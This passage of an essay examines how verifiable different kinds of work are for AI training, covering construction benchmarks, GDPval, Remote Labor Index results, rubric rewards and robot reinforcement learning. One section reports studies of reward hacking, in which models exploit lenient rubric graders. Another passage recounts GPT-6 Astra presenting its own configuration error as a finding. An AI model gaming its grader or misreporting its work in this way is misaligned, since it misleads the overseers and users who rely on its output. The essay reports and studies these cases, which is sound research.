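Every one of these benchmarks left out work that its makers couldn't score. *Buildrix* accepts a task only if a rubric can score the result numerically, and Han and colleagues required the same of the tasks they built with AI agents. Yang and colleagues chose timber framing because written rules settle what counts as correct. They had first tried bridges but dropped them because models could pass all the tests by working out a few measurements from the picture. Wei's caution about popular AI benchmarks applies here too, since these scores come from the part of construction that people had already made checkable.

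None of the tasks required a site visit. No agent had to find out what was behind an existing wall, get a clear answer from a subcontractor or decide whether plaster was dry enough to cover. The average of 78 therefore describes performance on eight well-specified computer tasks and does not measure the share of building work that AI can do.

The *PLE* scores have the opposite bias. For the tasks built with AI, one agent kept redesigning each task until another agent's average score fell below a target, and engineers then made many of them harder still. The best score on the benchmark, 50.6% by Claude Opus 5.5, is partly a product of that process. Its details are more informative than the average. On the tasks built with AI, the score for most items is

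0.4 × share of constraints met + 0.6 × design quality,

and the second term counts only if the design meets every hard constraint, which means every requirement for safety and feasibility. The model met 91% of the constraints on average, but only 41% of its items met all the hard ones. An item that meets 91% of its constraints and misses a hard one scores 0.36. This is Wentworth's point about essential properties in numerical form, because a cable schedule with one dangerously thin cable is a bad schedule however good the rest of it is.

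A developer can therefore have most of what makes code easy to train on when the work consists of drawings, calculations and building models. The files reset, many copies can run at once, and a program can return a score in seconds or minutes. The developer first has to pay an engineer to define what counts as correct, which costs between an hour's work and several thousand dollars per task, and then test the scoring program for false passes.

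None of this spending makes the building itself easier to check. An agent that finds the broken reference to sheet P-501 gets full marks even if the tiler who follows the corrected drawing folds the liner badly in the corner.

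## Expert grading of work that no program can score

An engineer can define in advance what a correct drawing reference looks like, and a program can then score any number of attempts. Such a program is much harder to write for a company logo, a legal memo or advice about a damp wall, so somebody qualified has to look at the work. AI developers buy a lot of this judgement. Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (about $133 each), according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

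### From a professional's work to a score

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Its procedure, with a rubric added at step 4, is roughly what a developer needs to turn professional judgement into a reward.

1. Recruit people who do the job. OpenAI asked for at least four years' experience, got an average of 14, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.
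2. Brief them. OpenAI's experts had to complete training and pass a quiz.
3. Have each expert write a task based on real work, with the files it needs and a finished version. Other experts then confirm that somebody in the same job could do it. Each GDPval task went through about five reviews.
4. Write a rubric. GDPval does without one and uses the expert's finished version as the standard.
5. Have other experts grade the attempts without telling them who or what produced each one.
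6. Settle disagreements by averaging the grades, taking a majority vote or asking a senior expert to decide.
7. Train a reward model on the grades, as in RLHF.

The first time an expert graded a GDPval task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361. Checking therefore took about a quarter of the time and money that doing the task did, a much smaller advantage than in Wei's sudoku example. At $86 a grade, scoring the 5.3 million attempts in the first DeepSeek-R1 run would cost about $456 million, while the whole run cost $202,000. Experts get faster when they grade many attempts at one task, but not thousands of times faster, so training on that scale depends on step 7.

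Writing the tasks is expensive too. According to Pareto AI's *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours on a training task, and the whole process can take four weeks. In one of the company's data science projects, about 70% of tasks needed changes to reach a useful difficulty. At an assumed $100 an hour, 40 hours would cost $4,000, close to the $4,663 that Google's engineers earned for each task they wrote from scratch. Pareto AI sells this service, so it has a reason to describe the work as difficult.

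The same caution applies to its estimate that about 90% of expert work depends on judgement that a program can't check. Its criticism of over-specified tasks is more convincing. To make a task gradable, writers add strict formatting and detailed instructions, which can remove the decisions that required an expert. The structured requests in *Buildrix*, which raised agents' scores so much, could have removed such decisions too.

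### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which do not include construction. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the largest total wages, provided the work was mostly digital. A language model labelled every task in the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance, were digital. The benchmark leaves out manual work and tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people, all of which are normal parts of a plumber's work.

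For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each model made three attempts per task, and three experts graded each attempt. The comparison wasn't completely blind, because models have recognisable habits. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues score a grade H as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

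1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

By this measure, pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement.

This gives a rough estimate of how reliable one expert is. If one of the two pieces of work is always better, nobody declares a tie, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability p, then two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. The gap t − f is then 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, close to the roughly 0.6 estimated earlier for the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A majority of three such experts would be right about 91% of the time.

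On the same assumptions, the automated grader is right about 75% of the time, a gap of about 0.5, so by the square rule it needs fewer than twice as many comparisons as an expert. Each comparison also costs far less. But some of its errors are consistent. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models tend to rate their own answers higher. A model trained on such grades could learn to imitate GPT-5's habits instead of doing better work.

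Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 comparison, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Appearance affected the grades. A prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them, along with other checks, raised its results by five percentage points. A second group of experts examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They judged 23% of it better than the professional's and about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

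Checking also uses up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as a professional. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the work whenever the model's version loses, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time.

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, that comes to about 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert working alone, so the speed advantage falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

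### Would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. Their benchmark has 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Most came from freelancers who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. That is far less than a newly written task costs, because a client had already paid for the work.

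The researchers tried giving each project a rubric, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. Instead, three evaluators each read the client's request, look at the professional's version and judge the AI's version as a whole, and the majority decides. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours.

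The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, well above 71%, but nearly every AI deliverable failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables would still agree 94% of the time. The researchers' audit of every success is better evidence that the few passes were real. When evaluators compared two AI versions, they gave the same verdict only 56.9% of the time, although they seldom chose opposite winners. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

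In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. These were mostly small jobs, since together they accounted for 1.2% of the total price. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

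### One employer's standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee. It still counts a score of 65% as a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix the other 35%.

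In one experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran, it set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. A program that checked whether the report was complete and the percentages added up would have passed it. A researcher had to read the work to notice that the interpretation was wrong.

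*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault in anything meant to replace human graders at step 7. These results reflect one small organisation's expectations. Epoch's staff nonetheless now use AI for one part of a job, a simple charting task. Epoch dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try.

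### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubric rewards can improve a model's medical answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model can raise such rewards without improving. The researchers trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger model applied them in others. Three leading models then graded the answers again, and the researchers counted credit given by the original grader as wrong only if all three rejected it.

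Before training, the weaker grader wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. During training, its error rate on criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, this rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at a score of 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

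The cases where a grader wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size, and the proportions were similar for both graders. The examples below illustrate each group using advice about a damp wall.

| Grader's mistake | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | Check the gutter and the window sill | Only the gutter |
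| Treats something unstated as stated | 35% | Warn against painting before the wall is dry | "Let the wall dry", with no mention of paint |
| Accepts a loose match | 29% | Measure the humidity in the room | A general remark that humidity causes damp |

A better grader reduces these mistakes, but it can't correct a bad rubric. After a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights, so an answer gained credit for each required item and lost none for wrong or useless additions. Under such a rubric, an answer that listed every possible cause of damp would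 score very well.

The judges without a rubric were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show what doctors would have preferred. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but that comparison used the rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training grader's score and a stronger grader's, since a widening gap is a sign that the model is exploiting the rubric. To reduce this, it leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never practises against exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training instead, because dropping criteria at random leaves the faulty rubric in place. For advice on damp, a repair might be a criterion that subtracts points for recommending work the wall doesn't need, though the person writing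 it would have to know what the wall needs.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic.

Rubrics can also supplement tests. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that used tests for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either reward alone.

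### Whether this work is improving without tests

These results support the optimistic argument that easy testing may matter less than Wei's law implies, because models have improved quickly at work that no program can mark. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, where the number of projects that people judged acceptable rose from six to about 99 in 13 months. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scores 75.5% on long tasks in banking, law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but Mercor built that benchmark with its own experts and sells the same kind of expertise.

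However, readers can't tell from a hand-graded score which rewards a developer used in training. Practice on software tasks also teaches a model to operate programs, inspect its files and keep working for hours, and these skills help it make an animation or a floor plan. Many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index were ones that a program can detect. Of the AI deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes.

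Evaluators recorded poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables. If later agents had fixed every problem except poor quality, the success rate could have risen to about 54%. The true limit is probably lower, because a corrupted file can hide poor work. Later agents therefore probably also had to improve quality to reach a 41.3% success rate.

Epoch's results partly support the optimists. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on its hand-graded tasks. If skill at testable work carried over automatically to everything else, their scores on the hand-graded tasks should have been closer. Training on expert judgement might explain part of the difference, but so might many other choices the two companies made.

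The choice of projects limits how far the argument extends. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They excluded physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects produced files that an evaluator could open and judge in about 11 minutes. The rise to 41.3% is good evidence that models can improve quickly at work that people have to grade, as long as graders can inspect the finished product.

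### A tradesperson grades advice about a damp wall

Suppose a householder sends an AI model a photograph of a brown patch on the outside wall of a bedroom, just above a socket. The model replies that the cause is probably condensation. It recommends opening the windows and fitting an extractor fan, and tells the householder to switch off the socket's circuit until an electrician has tested it.

An electrician can grade the last instruction from the text alone, because it is sensible no matter what is making the wall wet. The diagnosis of condensation is harder to grade. It is a reasonable guess from the photograph, but the photograph leaves out most of what someone in the room would use to test it.

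| What the photograph leaves out | Why it matters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| When the patch gets wetter | Rain points to a gutter, sill or crack, and cold nights point to condensation | Ask the householder, or visit more than once |
| How deep the damp goes | Condensation usually starts at the surface | Take moisture readings at several depths |
| What is behind the plaster | A leaking pipe can wet the wall in any weather | Pressure-test the pipes, or open the wall |
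| What is outside | A blocked gutter or soil piled against the wall can let water in | Walk round the house |
| How the wall sounds and smells | Loose plaster sounds hollow, and hidden mould can smell musty | Tap the wall and get close to it |

A good answer would include some of these questions before offering a diagnosis, and a rubric could give credit for them. This may be hard for models. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

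The union carpenter Lance Mazzariello describes a similar limit in drawings. In Mazzariello (2026), *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong*, a younger worker studies a drawing in which every dimension is correct, and an experienced one looks at the drawing, then at the wall, and says it won't work. Mazzariello says the experienced worker is usually right. This is one carpenter's opinion, but somebody grading the drawing at a desk could not make that judgement without seeing the wall.

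Rewarding an answer because it sounds right to an electrician can therefore be very different from rewarding it because it worked on site. Suppose 100 householders send almost identical photographs of a damp wall. The cause is condensation in 60 homes, rain in 25 and a leaking pipe in 15. The model blames condensation every time, and a tradesperson at a desk passes every answer because condensation is the most likely explanation of each photograph. The 60 correct diagnoses and the 40 wrong ones all pass, so t and f are both 1 and the grades carry no information about which walls will dry.

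A developer could instead ask the householders six months later whether the damp patch had gone, which would cost very little. But some would not reply, some would have ignored part of the advice, and a dry summer might have cleared the patch temporarily. An electrician's test of the socket circuit would give a more reliable result, but it would cover only the wiring.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show how well models advise on damp walls, because both leave out physical trades. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that also leaves them out. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose these fields because they expect the most capable models to have the greatest effect there, and they argue that many jobs can't justify the price of the best models. If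 AI companies think the same way, they may buy less feedback from plumbers than from bankers, even where a plumber could grade the work well.

A trade licensing exam would be cheaper to use, because a program can mark it against an answer key. A high score would be good evidence that a model knew the rules of the jurisdiction that set the exam, but not that it could tell condensation from a leak in a particular bedroom.

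A developer could measure how reliable the desk grades are by sending tradespeople to some of the homes and comparing what they find with the grades. At the $300 a visit assumed earlier, visiting all 100 would cost $30,000, about as much as 350 expert grades for GDPval.

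## Field attempts to record, measure and automate physical work

In October 2026, the AI data company HUMXN began paying for tradespeople to visit homes and record repairs, not check them. According to HUMXN (2026), it pays for selected plumbing, electrical, heating and air-conditioning jobs in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, as well as duct and carpet cleaning. The householder pays nothing, and the technician does a normal job while wearing recording equipment. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes the recordings as video. HUMXN turns them into training data for robotics companies. It chose cities with different climates, buildings and equipment. The cities also have different building rules, so each recording needs a label for the place and date.

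### What a recording leaves out

Like the bug fixes that developers turn into coding tasks, a service call starts with a fault and ends with a repair. A recording of a plumber's call can show what the plumber examines, which tools they choose and how they decide the job is finished, much of which manuals leave out.

The recording stops when the plumber leaves, though, and HUMXN's announcement mentions no later check on the repair. A joint that will drip in three months can look the same on video as one that will last for decades. A robot could learn how to move a wrench from either video, but not which joint would last.

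HUMXN could probably get some of the missing results easily, because its partner companies presumably know which customers called them back. Those records would miss leaks nobody had noticed.

Cleaning is easier to label. Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data* describes a similar offer in New York from a start-up called Shift, whose cleaners wear head-mounted cameras. When a cleaner does a bathroom, the last minute of video shows most of what a customer would want to know about the result.

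### How a robot practises

A robot can learn by imitating recordings, but reinforcement learning requires it to make its own attempts and get a score for each. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) automated most of this process in *AutoEval* for a cheap robot arm that opened and closed a drawer, moved a plastic eggplant and folded a cloth. They used the system to test robot models, the AI programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Reinforcement learning follows the same steps but also uses the scores to update the model.

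1. **Attempt.** The robot receives an instruction such as "close the drawer" and has a limited number of movements to carry it out.
2. **Detect success.** A camera takes a picture, and a model answers a question such as "is the drawer open?" The researchers trained this detector on about 1,000 pictures, which they can collect in under ten minutes.
3. **Reset.** A second control program undoes the attempt, for instance by opening the drawer again. Another detector confirms that the reset worked.
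4. **Stop if necessary.** Software keeps the arm inside a boundary, limits its force and restarts failed motors. If an object falls out of reach, the software messages a person.
5. **Repeat.** In training, the computer also adjusts the robot model to make successful movements more likely.

In 24 hours, one robot made about 850 attempts and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for a person running the same attempts by hand. Preparing a new task takes a person one to three hours, but after that the checks and resets need almost no human work.

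But one robot can make only one attempt at a time. At 850 a day, it would need 17 years to make the 5.3 million attempts in the first DeepSeek-R1 run.

The reset was also incomplete because it didn't cool the motors. They overheated after about eight hours, and the scores fell although the robot model hadn't changed. Zhou and colleagues now pause the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. A drawer is about the easiest thing in a house to reset, but a robot could not undo a shower floor it had just laid and reuse the mortar.

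### Hundreds of attempts instead of millions

Robots have recently learned useful skills from surprisingly little practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) trained robots at Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026), from the same company, focused on short, precise jobs such as driving a screw. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) had a robot unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. The table gives one task from each paper.

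| Study | Task | Practice | Success before | Success after | What people did during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Fold a shirt with the collar facing up | 1,200 attempts | Often failed | 97% | Judged results and reset the shirt |
| Xu and colleagues | Drive a small screw | 400–1,000 attempts (range for four tasks) | 20% | 65% | Judged results, reset the scene and sometimes took control |
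| Su and colleagues | Move a cable between routers | 29 minutes | 50% | 95% | Reset the scene when the robot couldn't |

Xu and colleagues' practice times leave out a lot of waiting. In their network cable task, the robot outperformed its starting model after five minutes of practice on the hard part of plugging in the cable, but the experiment had taken about 40 minutes by then. The rates for this task are approximate because they come from 20 attempts before practice and 20 after.

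*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that success on its four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

These numbers weaken the earlier cost argument, which assumed 10,000 attempts and came to about $23 million for shower floors. At the same $2,300 for each floor and its inspection, 200 attempts would cost $460,000 and 1,200 would cost about $2.8 million, which a large company could afford. But laying a shower floor takes days, compared with seconds for plugging in a cable, and can go wrong in many more ways. A robot that had mastered one bathroom might also need more practice in the next.

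The robots could learn quickly because they already had some skill. Amin and colleagues' model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Su and colleagues' robot practised only steps it already got right more than a quarter of the time. This fits Rad and colleagues' finding that pass-or-fail rewards can't teach a model to solve a problem if none of its attempts succeed.

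### Rewards for part of a job

A job with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of finishing the whole job is roughly

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If four steps of a robot's job each succeed 95% of the time and a fifth succeeds 40% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 33% of the time. Raising the weak step to 80% doubles that to 65%. Su and colleagues therefore let the robot practise only its weak steps and gave it a reward after each one. With a single reward at the end, a good movement early in the job would earn nothing if a later step failed.

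Building work already has checks between steps, such as the pressure test and the flood test, so a developer could reward each step separately. Each check would also have to confirm that the work was ready for the next step. In one of Su and colleagues' tasks, a robot could pick up an earbud but hold it at an angle that made it hard to insert. Similarly, a pipe can have no leaks and still leave no room for the shower floor to slope.

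Amin and colleagues made the reward more informative in another way. Their robot loses one point for each time step and many more if it fails. At 50 steps a second, folding a shirt in 80 seconds scores −4,000 and folding it in 120 seconds scores −6,000. A second model learns to predict the remaining score from camera images, which helps the training program identify good movements even in a failed attempt. This provides the graded reward Wei wanted, but grades only speed. In plumbing, it would score a quickly made joint that passed the pressure test above one that took longer to make but lasted longer.

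### How often the success detector is wrong

Su and colleagues had AI coding agents write the programs that judged whether a robot had succeeded at a task. To pass at picking up a toy brick, the robot had to lift it at least five centimetres and hold it for a second. People reviewed the programs' decisions on labelled attempts, and the agents then corrected the code. Progress in software can therefore make physical work easier to check.

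The method worked less well for earbuds. An earbud that has clicked into its charging case looks almost the same as one resting on top, so a person had to check the program's results. It would probably be similarly hard to tell on camera whether a pipe reaches the end of its fitting or stops just short.

Zhou and colleagues used only detectors that were right more than 95% of the time. They examined 50 attempts to put the eggplant in a sink and found three false passes, which they attribute to failed resets. The eggplant was presumably still in the sink from the previous attempt. Their automatic scores usually agreed closely with human scores, but the detector scored one robot model 12 out of 50 for folding cloth, while people scored it 3 out of 50. The two scores came from separate runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

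An accuracy of 95% also means little when faults are rare. If five in 100 pipe joints leaked, a detector that passed every joint would be 95% accurate.

General-purpose models make larger mistakes as judges. *RoboReward* (2026) compares models that watch a video of a robot and score its progress out of five. The best model was off by 0.67 points on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 0.69. Another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave a five to a robot that had left a drawer closed and a two to one that had opened it.

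Such mistakes can stop a robot from learning. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a detector that replaced a person pressing a key after each success. With the detector, a robot practising closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube succeeded more often, and people had to intervene less. With the RoboReward judge, which had trouble distinguishing near successes from real ones, the success rate didn't improve reliably and people had to keep intervening. Egashira and colleagues saw learning stall similarly when their arithmetic verifier accepted answers that were nearly right.

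A detector therefore has to be shown to work both on stored videos and in training. *RoboJev* (2026) offers a success detector that anyone can download, but its developers have not yet tested it in training.

### Simulated drawers and real ones

A developer can copy a simulated room as easily as a code repository and reset it instantly. Zhou and colleagues used SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the appearance of a real test scene, to test whether a robot that does well in simulation also does well in the real room. The table shows how many times each robot model closed a drawer in 50 attempts.

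| Robot model | Real drawer, judged by people | Simulated drawer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 49 | 23 |
| OpenVLA | 46 | 2 |
| Open π0 | 45 | 24 |
| SuSIE | 13 | 41 |

A developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen SuSIE, the worst of the four on the real drawer. The simulation was much better at predicting which models could open the same drawer. OpenVLA succeeded 40 times in reality and 32 times in simulation. A simulation can evidently match reality on one task but not on another, even when both tasks use the same drawer.

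These models were trained on images of real scenes, so for some of them the artificial images may have caused more errors than the simulated physics did. The comparison dates from early 2025, and newer simulators may be better. But friction and contact are hard to simulate accurately. Cloth and liquids are harder still, and SIMPLER couldn't simulate the cloth task at all.

Here is a rough guide to how this might apply to building work.

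| Task | Likely to simulate well? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route pipes through a new wall | Yes | The building model contains the positions and sizes |
| Calculate how far a frame sways | Yes | Engineers know the loads, materials and equations |
| Drill holes at marked points in a new ceiling | Mostly | The positions are exact, but the drill may hit steel inside the concrete |
| Fold a shower liner into a corner | No | The liner bends like cloth, and the wet mortar beneath it flows |
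| Unscrew a 60-year-old pipe fitting | No | Nobody knows how corroded it is until it turns or snaps |
| Find a leak behind old plaster | No | The drawings may be missing or wrong |

A developer could generate thousands of simulated houses with different amounts of corrosion and pipes in unexpected places. A robot that coped with all of them might cope with a real one. But somebody would first have to find out how often old fittings snap and where earlier plumbers ran the pipes. HUMXN's recordings could help with this even if nobody knew which repairs lasted, because they would show what technicians found when they opened the wall.

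### Building sites and factories

A robot's work on a building site is easiest to check when all that matters is position. Dusty Robotics, an American company, developed a small wheeled robot that prints a full-size floor plan on a concrete floor to show builders where the walls go. A laser instrument on a tripod tracks the robot's position. A builder can check the printed lines against the drawing with a tape measure or a second laser reading.

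If somebody sets up the laser in the wrong place, every line may be off by the same amount. Measuring from one line to another won't reveal the error, so the builder has to measure from a fixed point that the robot didn't use. Even if every line is correct, the lines are only the first part of the job, and a carpenter can still build the wall crooked.

Factories are better suited to training because the same product arrives at the same place many times a day, under the same lights and cameras. In one task, Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes that a real factory used for packaging. The robot practised in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which a person could take over. Afterwards it folded and labelled boxes within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time.

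Some builders already buy finished bathrooms, called pods, which a factory assembles and delivers by truck. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 pods and builds a $50,000 test station that floods each shower and measures the water level for $10 per pod. Testing them all would cost $150,000, compared with $3 million for visits at $300 each. Customers pay for the pods, which covers most of the cost of building each training attempt. The factory can also cut open a few finished showers to inspect the liner, and failed experiments never reach anyone's home.

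Factory building can also reduce the problem of local rules. In the United States, manufactured homes, which are built on a permanent chassis, follow one federal construction code instead of local codes. Other factory-built houses generally still have to meet the local rules where they are installed.

Transport can loosen a joint that passed its test in the factory, and somebody still has to set the house on a foundation and connect it to local pipes. Most plumbing repairs are also in existing houses, and a robot trained on identical new pods would have little experience of bathrooms where previous owners had moved the pipes.

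### Whether hardware or data is the main limit

One objection to this argument is that robots can't physically do trade work, so it hardly matters how anyone would check it. Fortune (2025) describes Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, which could fetch water from a refrigerator but struggled to fold a sweater. It can carry up to 55 pounds but isn't allowed to handle anything hot, heavy or sharp, which rules out much plumbing work.

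For finer work, however, the evidence suggests that the robot model is the limit, not the hardware. Practice raised the success rate of Su and colleagues' robot from 50% to 95% with the same arm. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, half of the trained robot's network-cable insertions were faster than every demonstration by a person steering the robot remotely. It had learned to press and wiggle the connector, which nobody had shown it. If a skilled person could do a job by steering the robot, the hardware is good enough and the robot model is the problem. A plumber could probably tighten a small fitting this way but not lift a cast-iron bath.

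Others think the main shortage is data. "We don't have a robot internet yet," Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan says in AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026). According to KEYT, the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month from about 4,000 people, and a Micro1 representative says robots probably need billions of hours. At 160,000 hours a month, Micro1 would take about 520 years to collect one billion.

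The best model in *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark run on real robots, succeeded in 43.7% of attempts on average. It put shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts, plugged in a network cable in 20% and never made a sandwich. These results are consistent with a shortage of data, and more demonstrations would probably help with all three tasks.

But the amount of video needed depends on whether it comes with a record of what worked. Amin and colleagues' robot learned to fold the shirt with its collar up from 1,200 scored attempts, without new demonstrations. The scored practice fixed a mistake that the earlier demonstrations had not corrected. This worked only because those demonstrations had already taught the robot to fold shirts, much as DeepSeek's base model had to know some mathematics before rewards could improve it. Training therefore needs both data and checking, and a billion hours of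 plumbing video would still leave a large gap if nobody recorded which repairs held.

The robotics literature puts more weight on the cost of the attempts themselves. *WorldSample* (2026) calls the cost of physical trial and error the fundamental bottleneck for this kind of training, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists slow interaction, expensive resets, wear, delayed rewards and safety risks. In the shower example, too, most of the cost came from building the floors. *BEE* (2026) argues that free exploration on real robots is so costly that human corrections are indispensable. Its method, which learns from such corrections, averaged a 91.2% success rate on three real tasks and one simulated one. But corrections are not always necessary, since Su and colleagues' robot learned the cable task without any during practice.

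Sensors and simulation can make feedback much easier to get when a result is visible immediately and a robot can undo it, as when it opens a drawer. They help less with concealed work. A moisture sensor behind the tiles could detect leaks for years without anyone breaking the floor, but the developer would still have to wait those years to learn which way of folding the liner had worked.
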